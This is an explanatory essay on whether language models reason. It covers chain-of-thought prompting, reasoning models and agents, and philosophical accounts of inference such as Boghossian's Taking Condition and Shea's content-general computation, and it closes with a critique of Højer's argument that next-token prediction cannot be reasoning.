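# What It Would Take for a Language Model to Count as Reasoning

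## Language models, reasoning models and what is in dispute

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. People use them to solve equations, write software and plan projects, all of which people ordinarily do by reasoning. Computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether the models reason too or instead complete patterns familiar from their training.

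### How the models work

A token is a piece of text, such as a short word, part of a longer one or a punctuation mark. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. During training, software adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that actually comes next in a document slightly more probable. This lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over a very large collection of text, where xₜ is the token at position t. To produce an answer, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. Much of the scepticism about whether language models reason starts from the fact that the training objective does not measure truth or validity.

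Whatever a model has already written becomes part of its input for the next token. Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google (2022) found a simple way to use this in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put a few solved examples in front of each question, with the steps written out as well as the answer. In one example, a man has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The new question was about a cafeteria with 23 apples that uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. After examples that gave only answers, the model answered 27. After examples with steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

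Wei and colleagues called the intermediate text a chain of thought. Given eight examples that included such text, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, reached the best accuracy then known on GSM8K, a standard set of mathematical word problems. Small models gained nothing, and their steps were fluent but illogical. To find out what produced the gain, Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots instead of steps. Accuracy stayed about where it had been without any steps, and the same happened when the steps came after the answer. The content of the steps therefore seemed to matter, at least in those models. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a contrasting 2024 result from New York University, in which strings of dots could substitute for a readable chain of thought under some conditions. Wei and colleagues left open whether the network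 was "reasoning".

Another group soon found that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to a question raised scores on several tests, even without worked examples.

OpenAI made this habit part of the training with o1, released in September 2024. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described o1 as a specialised extension of the step-by-step prompt. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts, a grader scores them, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) describes how developers commonly train models of this kind. Developers often begin by training the model on problems with detailed solutions written by people, which teaches it the format. People then rank solutions that the model has produced, and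 developers train a second network on the rankings as an automatic judge. In mathematics and programming, a program can grade solutions by checking the answer or running the code.

On the 2024 AIME, an examination for the strongest high-school mathematics students in the United States, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems on average. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74 per cent with a single attempt at each. Its accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more computation when answering.

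A language model with this further training is called a reasoning model, whether or not it actually reasons. OpenAI decided to show users a summary of o1's chain of thought instead of the original, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic also withhold their models' original chains of thought, which limits what outsiders can study. The researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine acknowledged that the failures they find, especially in smaller open models, may not occur in the strongest ones.

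An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, such as a web search, then the software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. This software, called the harness, supplies the tools, memory, checks and standing instructions. Subbarao Kambhampati, who works on AI planning at Arizona State University, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, both attribute part of the success of current systems to ordinary software of this sort. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, for example, relies on Lean, a program that checks proofs.

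As of December 2026, the strongest models can do original research in mathematics. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Agents have transformed software engineering since autumn 2025. Performance is still uneven across kinds of task, and progress has been steadiest where a program can check the result.

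### A trip to a conference

Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a team's trip to a conference in Lisbon. The user names the five travellers and their departure city but gives no travel dates or budget. The agent can search the web, buy plane tickets and book hotels.

One system might fill the gaps with typical values. Conference trips often last about three nights, with economy flights and a mid-priced hotel near the venue, so it books that. Every line of the itinerary looks right, but the plan is useless if two of the travellers are teaching a workshop the day before the conference opens, or if the hotel costs twice what their department will pay.

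Another system might start from what the trip requires. The travellers need flights and rooms, and which ones to book depends on the dates and the budget. The system looks up the dates of the event on the conference website. Only the user knows whether anyone has to arrive early and how much the team can spend, so the system asks, waits for the reply and then books.

The second system is plainly better for the user, but its behaviour does not show how it came to ask its questions. Travel agents often ask clients about dates and budgets, and many texts record this, so a system that only completes patterns could produce the same two questions because they usually follow such a request. Guessing is also not always a sign of poor reasoning. A sensible human assistant might assume three nights, say so, and offer to change it before paying for anything. A more informative test would be to give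 the dates and the budget but leave out the city of departure, and see whether the system asks about the city or asks about the budget again.

### Three questions that run together

People who argue about a case like this are often answering different questions, one of which is what the word "reasoning" means. Quanta Magazine gives an everyday definition of reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from one another. Mitchell's essay *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, written before o1, adds that reasoning must be general. Someone who can reason about addition can work out not just 23 + 37 but any other sum, and can quickly learn to add in a different number base. Kempt and Lavie take a less demanding view, on which a model that imitates thinking aloud, tests what it has produced and revises it is already performing a form of reasoning, even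 if it doesn't fully understand the concepts involved. Some philosophers set a stricter condition, that a reasoner must take the premises to support the conclusion. Two people could therefore agree on everything the trip-planning system did, including every computation inside it, and still disagree about whether to call it reasoning.

What the models do is an empirical question, and the answer doesn't depend on how anyone defines "reasoning". For example, does the system ask for a budget when the user hasn't given one, and not ask when the user has? Does it connect the dates to the flights by a procedure that would work equally well for an unfamiliar errand, or only for trips?

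Another question is what would count as evidence of reasoning. A correct answer is weak evidence of a general procedure if the model could have found the answer in its training text. Mitchell's essay cites Horace He, an undergraduate researcher at Cornell, who reported that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten programming problems published before its training data ended and none out of ten published afterwards. The sample is small, and the later problems may have been harder, but anyone who had seen only the first ten results would have had no reason to suspect memorisation. Better models have not removed this difficulty. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell maintains that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition.

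### From stochastic parrots to the quarrels of 2025 and 2026

The best-known phrase in the dispute, "stochastic parrots", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and colleagues. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper mainly reviewed the risks of ever larger language models, according to an announcement at the time by the University of Washington, where Bender teaches. Bender explained the metaphor in a 2021 interview with Tech Brew, saying that the model is "haphazardly fitting together what it's seen in training data". She was also concerned that English speakers supply a meaning whenever they see well-formed English, and so easily come to believe that the computer has said something.

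With the arrival of chains of thought, and then reasoning models, the argument shifted from how fluently models write to what problems they can solve. *The Illusion of Thinking*, published by a team at Apple in 2025, reported a "complete accuracy collapse" in reasoning models on puzzles beyond a certain complexity. In the same year, reasoning models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute, including Mitchell, then found that models could do well on a set of visual analogy puzzles by using surface-level shortcuts. Meanwhile, Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to rediscover or improve solutions to 67 mathematical problems.

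By 2026 the tone of the debate had worsened. In a position paper at a leading machine-learning conference, Kambhampati's group called on researchers to stop anthropomorphising intermediate tokens as "Reasoning/Thinking Traces". Kambhampati's working hypothesis is that the models do something closer to retrieving text from their training than to reasoning. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the earlier Apple results were wrong, and blamed them on a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. Kempt and Lavie concluded that the parrot metaphor had suited early language models but did not suit reasoning models.

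These researchers disagree less about results than their tone suggests. Kambhampati speaks of "wondrous times" and accepts the unit distance proof as a success. They disagree about what explains such successes and how much the explanation matters. Bubeck finds it more productive to discuss what the models can do. Mitchell replies that people need the right answer for the right reason if they are to trust the systems beyond fields where someone can verify the output. For example, a proof checker can certify a proof however the model arrived at it, but no program can do the same for the conference trip, where the itinerary has to suit five people whose constraints nobody has written down.

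### Wishful mnemonics

Some of the confusion comes from vocabulary, a problem AI researchers were warned about long before language models. In April 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott published *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, in which he made fun of several bad habits among AI researchers, himself included. One was the "wishful mnemonic". A mnemonic here is the name a programmer gives to part of a program as a reminder of its job. According to a blog post named after McDermott's paper (Paine, 2009), a mnemonic is wishful when it describes what the programmer would like the program to do instead of what it does.

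McDermott wrote that a researcher who names the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" "is (until proven innocent) merely begging the question". He recommended calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes the passage at length.

Mitchell extended the point to the names of tests. Researchers had given benchmarks, the standard sets of questions they use to compare systems, names such as "Reading Comprehension Dataset" and "General Language Understanding Evaluation". The benchmarks measured only narrow versions of these skills, and programs could score well on many of them through statistical shortcuts. But when programs overtook the human scores, news outlets ran headlines saying that computers were getting better than people at reading.

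"Reasoning model", "chain of thought" and "thinking tokens" are open to the same objection. In announcing o1, OpenAI wrote that it "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes". An observer can confirm that a chain of thought contains a passage withdrawing an earlier step, and that the final answer is more often right than before. The two sides dispute, among other things, whether that amounts to recognising a mistake. Calling a system a "stochastic parrot" assumes the opposite answer, and Kempt and Lavie worry that the label leads the public to underestimate the systems and the risks of using them. McDermott's remedy works against either kind of label. If the trip planner were called G0034, people would have to argue from what the user told it, what it asked and what it booked.

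## What counts as reasoning: the main philosophical accounts

Someone who remembers that it rained last night, and knows that if it rained then the streets are wet, can conclude that the streets are wet. Logicians call this form of argument modus ponens. It goes from p and "if p then q" to q, whatever p and q are about. The system planning the trip to Lisbon could use the same form. The conference opens on Monday morning, and if it does, the travellers must arrive by Sunday night, so they must arrive by Sunday night.

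Paul Boghossian's *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018) distinguishes an argument, which is a set of propositions, from an inference, which is "a movement of thought". A printer can put an argument on paper without reasoning. Philosophers disagree about what kind of movement an inference has to be, and so about whether only a responsible person can make one or a bird can too.

### Changing one's mind for a reason

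Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, starts from the philosopher Gilbert Harman's phrase "reasoned change in view". A person begins with some beliefs and, through reasoning, adds new ones, gives up old ones or both. This is different from doing logic. Someone who believes both premises about the rain and then sees dry streets will probably give up one of the premises, and that is reasoning too.

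A bang on the head can also change a person's beliefs, so something must distinguish reasoned changes from other changes. Boghossian proposes the Taking Condition, which requires the reasoner to take the premises to support the conclusion and to draw the conclusion because of that. Someone who takes the rain to support the conclusion that the streets are wet, but believes this only because a neighbour said so, has not inferred it from the rain.

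The main reason for holding the Taking Condition is that weaker conditions seem to count mere association as inference. Boghossian imagines a depressive who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", goes on to think about how much suffering there is in the world. The content of the first thought reliably triggers the second. But the depressive does not treat the fun as a reason to believe in the suffering, and nobody would criticise the belief about suffering as badly supported by the fun. When someone makes an inference, in the sense Boghossian cares about, they base the conclusion on the premises, so other people can assess that basis and hold them responsible for reasoning well or badly.

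The taking need not be explicit. Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, describes a slow kind of reasoning in which a person asks what follows from p, has the impression that q follows, checks whether q is less plausible than the denial of p, and only then accepts q. The conclusion about wet streets comes much faster, but Boghossian holds that the taking is still there, tacitly. He compares it to the rules for unlocking a phone, which people learn explicitly, then follow without thinking, and try to recall when the phone doesn't respond. One sign of the tacit taking is that a person can always put "so" or "therefore" in front of the conclusion.

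John Broome bases reasoning on rules instead. Conor McHugh and Jonathan Way's *What is Reasoning?* quotes his account, on which a reasoner operates on the contents of conscious attitudes, such as beliefs or intentions, by following a rule, and so acquires a new attitude. Broome accepts that someone who follows a rule of moving from "it is raining" and "if it is raining the snow will melt" to "I hear trumpets" is reasoning, though badly. McHugh and Way object that a person could follow this rule while knowing that the weather has nothing to do with trumpets. The Taking Condition rules out that case, since the person doesn't take the weather to support anything about trumpets.

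On Boghossian's account, the trip planner would need to believe that the conference opens on Monday, take this to support a Sunday arrival, and settle on Sunday because of that. The system would therefore need some state that connects the opening day to the arrival day as a reason for it and that leads to the booking. Writing "so they must arrive by Sunday night" would not be enough, because the system could write "so" just because the word often comes before such sentences in ordinary text.

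Even that would not satisfy Boghossian, who excludes machines because people do not hold them responsible for their reasoning, only, at best, their designers, builders or users. The exclusion therefore depends more on responsibility than on what happens inside the machine. Boghossian acknowledges that he is stipulating a notion of inference, the one epistemology needs for judging how well people manage their beliefs. He allows that transitions between states on the basis of their content may account for what people call inference in machines, animals and the visual system. His refusal to call it inference is of little help in deciding whether the trip planner can work out an arrival day for an unfamiliar event.

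### Achilles and the Tortoise

The best-known objection to the Taking Condition goes back to Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue between Achilles and the Tortoise. Achilles presents two premises and a conclusion that follows from them. The Tortoise accepts the premises but not the conclusion, and gets Achilles to write down a third premise, which says that if the first two are true, so is the conclusion. The Tortoise accepts this as well, still declines the conclusion, and asks for another premise linking all three to the conclusion. The list of premises grows forever, and the Tortoise never has to draw the conclusion.

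Suppose that taking the rain to support the conclusion is just believing that if it rained, and if rain makes the streets wet, then the streets are wet. This belief looks like one of Achilles's extra premises. The person still has to get from it to the conclusion, and if that takes another inference, they must also take the premises of that inference to support its conclusion. A similar regress threatens if the person has to infer that the premises support the conclusion, because that earlier inference would have the same requirement.

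Boghossian replies that people arrive at the most basic takings by intuition rather than by inference. Someone has a vivid impression that whenever the premises of a modus ponens are true, the conclusion must be true too. He compares the step from the taking to the conclusion to a tennis player acting on an intention to play a backhand if the ball comes to the left and a forehand if it comes to the right. The intention is general and conditional, yet it controls the stroke without any inference during the rally. The example makes it plausible that some guiding states can operate without a further inference. The appeal to intuition is harder to assess, and much harder to apply to a language model, since nobody has said what would count as a vivid intellectual impression in a model.

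Declan Smithies argues in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that the condition cannot plausibly explain all the knowledge people ordinarily think they have gained by inference, and that philosophers can understand inference without it. He does not claim that the condition is incoherent.

According to *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), many philosophers and cognitive scientists also object that accounts of this kind demand too much intellect, and so exclude large amounts of reasoning that may occur unconsciously or in animals. One disputed case is the piping plover, a bird that feigns a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest. It stops doing this for a particular animal once it learns that the animal is harmless. A frog, by contrast, keeps snapping at metal pellets that roll past like flies. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith counts the plover as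 reasoning because it combines what it perceives with stored information about the past. Boghossian answers that the depressive's thoughts also interact on the basis of their content, and he doubts that animals could have done otherwise in the way that responsibility requires. So critics of the Taking Condition need some other way to distinguish the plover from the depressive.

### Applying the same procedure to any content

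Nicholas Shea's *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* (2021) distinguishes content-specific from content-general transitions (Shea calls the latter "non-content-specific") without mentioning persons or responsibility. A content-specific transition depends on what its inputs are about. A network learns to give one output for one range of inputs and a different output for another, and what it has learned about the first range may be no help with the second. Millière and Buckner give the example of a model that has learned to produce "cat" after "Curiosity killed the". A content-general transition applies the same procedure whatever its inputs are about.

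Modus ponens is the standard example of a content-general procedure. It works for nonsense as well as for rain and streets. From "the blicket is dorp" and "if the blicket is dorp then the wug is fim", we can infer "the wug is fim". In the conference case, a system might have a learned link from conferences that open on Monday to flights on Sunday. It would then need separate links for conferences that open on Thursday, and might have none for a court hearing. A system with a content-general procedure would use the rule about arriving the night before to work out the arrival day for any event and day it was given.

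Every neural network multiplies and adds numbers in the same way whether the text is about Lisbon or cheese, and the computer that runs it executes general instructions, so at that level everything is content-general. Shea draws the distinction at a higher level, among the patterns of activity that represent things, and asks how one pattern leads to another. To qualify, a model would have to transform those patterns by a common procedure that also applies to new contents.

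Shea considers content-specific computation well suited to familiar, stable tasks because, after a lot of training, it gives quick answers with little computation. Content-general computation is more flexible but can require much more processing. He argues that human thought uses both, with concepts connecting the two. Millière and Buckner point out that people, too, are more likely to accept an invalid argument when they find its conclusion believable. So a model may have a general procedure even if content influences its answers, but that influence shows that any such procedure doesn't always determine them.

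Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum set a higher standard with what they call "bare inferential transitions". They want to allow for inference that is unconscious and automatic but still differs from association. As Millière and Buckner summarise it, such a transition has to be content-general and also meet two further conditions:

- its inputs must have a language-like structure, with parts that can recur in other combinations;
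- the rule that governs it must be a logical one, suited to leading from truths to truths.

The conditions exclude many general procedures. A program that reverses the word order of any sentence works on structured inputs regardless of their subject, but it doesn't tend to preserve truth. Modus ponens meets the conditions. The premise "if it rained then the streets are wet" contains "it rained" and "the streets are wet" as parts. The rule matches the first part to the other premise and gives the second as the conclusion, and nobody has to be aware of this or take responsibility for it.

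The trip planner makes a bare inferential transition only if its internal state for the conditional contains the opening day and the arrival day as separable parts, and a logical rule operates on those parts. A language model's internal states may not have the structure of sentences, even though the model reads and writes sentences. Experiments on small networks have found procedures for tracking variables that work regardless of content, but Millière and Buckner leave open whether these procedures have the required format and are as robust as a built-in logical rule.

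### Buckner's lower bound

Cameron Buckner, who co-wrote *The Philosophy of Language Models*, has elsewhere proposed a much lower threshold, meant to accommodate flexible thinking in animals without language. On this view, the representations can resemble a mental map or model rather than sentences, and the rules need not be logical. A practical inference can consist of judging a situation to be similar to others, using rules of thumb that work well in the animal's environment.

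The plover could plausibly count as reasoning on this account, because it groups an approaching animal with dangerous or harmless ones and acts accordingly, without anything like the sentence "if this is a fox, feign injury". A person could also prepare for wet streets this way, by recognising that the morning resembles others after rain and reaching for boots. Modus ponens describes the result, but the person need not have gone through its steps. A trip planner could compare the Lisbon conference with other trips and choose an early arrival because the conference resembles trips where the traveller had a duty on the first morning.

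Buckner's lower bound excludes some systems that respond to similarity, which is easy to miss because similarity also drives pattern completion. Millière and Buckner say that a language model would need structure-sensitive procedures that generalise and operate over its internal vectors, "rather than just activating memorized input‐output patterns". Whether the trip planner qualifies depends on which similarities it uses. A system that matched cases by the duty on the first morning could extend its method to a wedding where one guest is giving a speech, but a system that matched the words "Lisbon" and "conference" to an itinerary from its training would have no method to extend.

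### Reasoning with an aim

Some philosophers think that even a strict account of single steps leaves out their purpose. Paul Grice discussed this in Oxford lectures in the late 1970s, later published as *Aspects of Reason* (2001). The Grice Club (2020), a blog about his work, gives this example: I have two hands; if I had three more, I would have five; if I then had double that number, I would have ten; if four were removed, six would remain; so I would then have four more hands than I have now. Each step is correct, but people hesitate to call the sequence reasoning because it is pointless. For Grice, reasoning is typically an attempt to solve a problem, and it succeeds if the problem is solved.

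Grice also thought that actual reasoning is usually less complete than a textbook argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes his example of Jill, who reasons that Jack is an Englishman and will therefore be brave. If someone asks why that follows, she may say that all the English are brave, or that the English are brave when injured. She may be supplying a premise she is now willing to stand by, rather than reporting one she already had in mind. Grice therefore defined good reasoning first, as the unimpaired use of an ability to move from thoughts one has reasons for to further thoughts one then has reasons for. He defined bad reasoning as a use of the same ability that is impaired, though not too badly.

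McHugh and Way develop the idea of an aim more systematically. They argue that reasoning has an aim that determines what makes it good, just as a knife's purpose of cutting determines what makes a knife good. The aim is to get things right, which they call getting "fitting" attitudes. A belief is fitting if it is true, and an intention is fitting if the action is worth choosing. Modus ponens is a good rule because it leads from true beliefs to true beliefs. In its practical counterpart, someone who intends an end and believes that some means is necessary for it comes to intend the means. For example, a planner that intends to get the team to the opening session and believes that this requires a Sunday flight can then intend to book one.

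McHugh and Way think the aim of getting things right has to regulate the process of reasoning itself. In this respect, they think reasoning is more like building a house than playing chess. Nobody can intentionally build a house without being guided by the aim of providing shelter, but people can play chess without trying to win, because conventions settle what counts as winning. When a user asks a system to plan a trip, the request sets a standard for judging the itinerary, but the system reasons, in their sense, only if the aim of getting things right guides the steps by which it produces the itinerary.

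McHugh and Way avoid a new regress by denying that reasoners must think about the aim and infer what would serve it. The aim shows in how people handle their rules. People normally believe what others tell them, but not when they know the speaker is a liar. When modus ponens leads to a conclusion they can't believe, they reconsider a premise. A trip planner guided in the same way would stop relying on a conference website when it found that the page gave last year's dates. If it found that two of the travellers couldn't arrive on Sunday, it would reconsider the assumption that everyone had to attend the opening.

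An aim also explains why questions belong in the debate. McHugh and Way observe that in the clearest cases people reason about a question, such as whether something is true or whether to do something. What someone is trying to settle determines what information they need. Once the planner is trying to produce a trip that five people can take and their department can afford, it needs to know the budget, whereas a system writing a paragraph about Lisbon would not.

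McHugh and Way restrict their aim-based account to conscious, active reasoning by a person, so even a model that handled its rules in all the right ways might fall outside it. Ulf Hlobil's *Goodness-Fixing Isn't Good Enough* (2018) argues that the account fails to explain what is wrong with reasoning in a way one believes to be bad. The Taking Condition can explain this, because someone who believes that the premises do not support the conclusion can hardly take them to support it.

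### Do models have beliefs?

The demanding accounts supply a short argument that language models do not reason:

1. To reason is to change beliefs or intentions on the basis of other beliefs or intentions.
2. So anything that reasons has beliefs or intentions.
3. Language models have neither.
4. So language models do not reason.

The argument is valid, and anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject the first premise or the third. Shea, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, and Buckner all describe inference as a transition between representations, which need not be beliefs, and so give grounds for rejecting the first. The premise is too narrow even on a view closer to Boghossian's, because a mathematician can suppose that there is a largest prime number and work out what follows without believing it. Crispin Wright (2012) asked whether Boghossian had confused inference in general with coming to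 a conclusion, and Boghossian later agreed that people can infer from suppositions. A defender of the argument can repair it by saying that reasoning requires some attitude, not necessarily belief, but must then show that models cannot even suppose things.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that models cannot plausibly have the kinds of intentions that would give their words literal meaning. If they are right, part of the third premise is true, but the lack of those intentions would not by itself show that models have no beliefs.

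In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein say that nearly every theory of belief and desire appeals to some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act, and they consider the two separately. They conclude that language models do have internal representations. They find evidence that models meet each of the conditions set by leading theories, including that internal states carry information about the world, affect what the system does and result from a process of selection. Their main example is a network trained only on lists of Othello moves. A separate program could work out the position on the board from the network's internal activity, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

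Goldstein and Levinstein reach no verdict on whether models have dispositions to act, and regard models' behaviour in games as suggestive but not decisive. The answer depends largely on whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. A person who believes that a conference opens on Monday will rely on that belief when booking a flight, answering a colleague and setting an alarm. If a model gave different opening days when the question was worded differently, it would be hard to say which it believed. Their findings are enough for accounts that require only representations, but leave the third premise undecided for accounts that require beliefs.

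Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reject the premise outright, and without looking inside the models. They begin with what they take to be a plain observation, that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. They then add a chain of connections:

- anything that reliably answers questions on a topic correctly knows things about the topic, and anything that knows things believes them;
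- to answer is to perform an action, anything that acts has intentions, and anything with intentions has goals;
- anything that can choose actions to achieve its goals, and choose answers to questions, can reason both practically and theoretically.

They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. They claim that it is reasonable to infer each capacity from the one before it unless there is strong evidence against doing so, not that the connections are metaphysically necessary. In their defence, people attribute beliefs to one another every day without examining each other's brains.

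The argument depends mostly on its opening observation. Everyone can observe that the system produces "Paris" when a user types a question about the capital of France, but a sceptic will say that describing this as understanding and answering already assumes what the argument is meant to prove, much as naming a program UNDERSTAND does. The connections between answering, believing and intending raise another difficulty. People have learned to rely on them from dealing with other people, in whom they hold. Whether they also hold in a language model is part of the dispute, and the instability that concerns Goldstein and Levinstein is a reason to check.

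### The argument from rationality

Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, give a different argument that ChatGPT does not think. They claim that thinkers are by nature rational, so if ChatGPT thinks, it is rational. But they also claim that if ChatGPT thinks, it handles its evidence badly and to that extent is not rational. Since it cannot be both rational and not rational, they conclude that it does not think. If reasoning is a kind of thinking, it follows that ChatGPT does not reason either.

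One argument for the first premise is that a language model is trained only on words, so its evidence is about which words tend to follow which, and that is no basis for a view about hotels or flights. The reply is that text can carry information about things other than text. People wrote about Lisbon because of what they found there, and someone who has never visited the city can learn a good deal about it by reading. Millière and Buckner add that when developers adjust a model to give factually accurate answers, they select internal states for their contribution to getting facts about the world right, and that on some theories of representation this gives those states the function of representing things in the world.

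This reply weakens the support for the first premise without refuting it. A system might represent the conference, the hotel and the budget and still respond badly to evidence about them, for example by keeping to last year's dates after reading this year's announcement. How badly it would have to respond depends on how rational the second premise requires thinkers to be. People often commit fallacies, such as inferring p from "if p then q" and q, so no human would be a thinker if thinkers had to be perfectly rational. If they need only be mostly rational, occasional blunders by ChatGPT will not support the first premise, and the argument needs evidence of a more general failure.

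Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, argue that the argument from rationality fails, and that it also leaves open the possibility that models think only by association, with one thought bringing on another without being a reason for it. They hold that if language models think at all, this is probably how. The trip planner would then resemble Boghossian's depressive. The thought of a Monday opening would bring on the thought of a Sunday flight, perhaps very reliably, but the planner would not have inferred that the travellers had to leave on Sunday.

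## Pattern completion and the argument that prediction cannot be reasoning

People use "pattern completion" to describe several processes in a language model, including association and others that are much closer to reasoning. An argument that one of these processes isn't reasoning may fail when applied to another.

### Four ways to answer one question

Suppose the main hall at the Lisbon conference has 36 rows of 47 seats, and someone asks a language model how many people can sit down. The answer is 36 × 47 = 1,692. A system could reach it, or come close, in several ways:

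- Recalling a stored text. The question and its answer appeared together in the training data, and the system reproduces the answer.
- Interpolating between stored cases. Suppose the system has stored that 35 rows of 45 seats hold 1,575 people and that 37 rows of 49 seats hold 1,813. The new hall lies halfway between them, so the system averages the two and answers 1,694, which is close but wrong.
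- Matching a solution template. Textbooks contain many exercises about rows of seats, and most of the solutions multiply the two numbers. The system recognises the type of exercise and does the same.
- Applying a general procedure. The system works out which seats people can use and counts them by a method that works for any numbers, such as long multiplication.

These differ in what they predict when someone changes the numbers or the story.

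| How the system answers | 38 rows of 52 seats | 3,604 rows of 4,715 seats | 36 rows of 47 seats, with 5 rows closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Wrong, unless this text is stored too | Wrong | Probably 1,692 again |
| Interpolation | Roughly right | Far off, with no stored cases nearby | Probably close to 1,692 |
| Template | 1,976 | Right, if it can multiply large numbers | 1,692, unless it has a template for closed rows |
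| General procedure | 1,976 | 16,992,860 | 1,457 |

Recall, interpolation and templates all produce an answer because it resembles what followed similar inputs in training. A general procedure doesn't depend on that resemblance, even if a system learns the procedure from examples, as children do. If "pattern" also covers long multiplication, it no longer contrasts with reasoning, at least on accounts that require only content-general computation. Boghossian would still ask whether the system took its premises to support the answer, but he would ask the same about a person who multiplied by rote.

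Real models don't always fit one row of the table. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced how several language models did simple sums. They found neurons that implemented crude rules, such as responding when one of the numbers fell within a certain range. No single rule gave the answer, but together the rules explained most of the models' accuracy. They concluded that the models used a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorisation. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) reports something similar for patterns supplied in the prompt. The models' ability to continue these patterns went beyond memorisation, but it did not show that they had a symbolic algorithm that works regardless of the task and the tokens.

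*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) defines pattern matching more narrowly, as learning that two fragments of input have the same effect on the output and then treating one like the other in new combinations. Pattern matching in this sense extends only to the cases that such substitutions cover. A system that gave the same answer for 47 rows of 36 seats as for 36 rows of 47, because the order of the numbers makes no difference in multiplication, would not be pattern matching by this definition.

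### Højer's argument

Some critics think the way language models work already rules out reasoning, so nobody needs to find out which of these processes a model uses. Højer (2025) gives a mathematical version of this argument in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*.

Højer begins with definitions from the research literature, which mostly describe reasoning as thinking about something logically and systematically. Højer then describes a language model as a Markov kernel, κ(· | x), which maps each context x, a limited number of tokens from a finite vocabulary, to probabilities for the next token. The next token depends only on the current context, not on how that context came about. Suppose "sat" is the most probable word after "The cat", and the software always picks the most probable word. The model will then produce the same text whether it starts from "The cat" or from "The cat sat".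 The model produces a chain of thought by applying this same mapping repeatedly.

Højer then asks what it would mean for such a mapping to respect logic, and proposes two conditions. The first is transformation invariance:

V(κ(· | x), κ(· | t(x))) ≤ ε, for every change t that preserves the logic

V measures the distance between two probability distributions as the largest difference in the probability they assign to any one group of tokens. If t swaps the order of two premises, for instance, the model's predictions should barely change. ε is the most they may change, so at ε = 0 they must stay the same.

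The second condition is inferential invariance:

κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ, whenever a logical rule leads from x to y

In the modus ponens about the conference, x would contain the two premises and y would contain the conclusion that the travellers must arrive by Sunday. The model should give this conclusion a probability close to 1, and should still do so after changes that preserve the logic.

Training rewards predictions that match the training text and does not directly reward meeting either condition. If a model comes close to meeting both, Højer therefore attributes this to regularities in that text. Models also often violate the conditions. Højer concludes that models do not reason in the sense of the definitions, and that researchers should speak of "inference" instead. In statistics, inference means generalising from a sample, and in machine learning it usually means prediction.

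The formulas need some correction. If a change renames the hall from "Atlantic" to "Pacific" and the question is about its name, the probabilities should shift to the new name. A model may also follow two premises with a third rather than a conclusion, as people do, without making a logical error. The new word, "inference", is also a problem, because Boghossian and other philosophers use it for the very thing that models may lack.

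### Does "not enforced" mean "not there"?

The argument relies most heavily on inferring that a model does not reason because training does not require it to. An exam that marks only final answers does not force pupils to learn long multiplication, but many learn it anyway because it is the most reliable way to get the answers right. Similarly, a network might get better at predicting the token after "36 × 47 =" by learning to multiply, or it might end up with a collection of heuristics. The training objective alone does not determine which. For reasoning models, the objective also goes beyond matching text, because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers.

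Højer writes that measuring ε and δ would only illustrate how stable the kernel is. So even a model that met both conditions perfectly would not count as reasoning, and describing the model as a kernel would have to be enough to rule out reasoning. It isn't enough, because the same description fits a pocket calculator, which multiplies by a general procedure. The calculator has a finite number of states, and each one leads to a single next state with probability 1.

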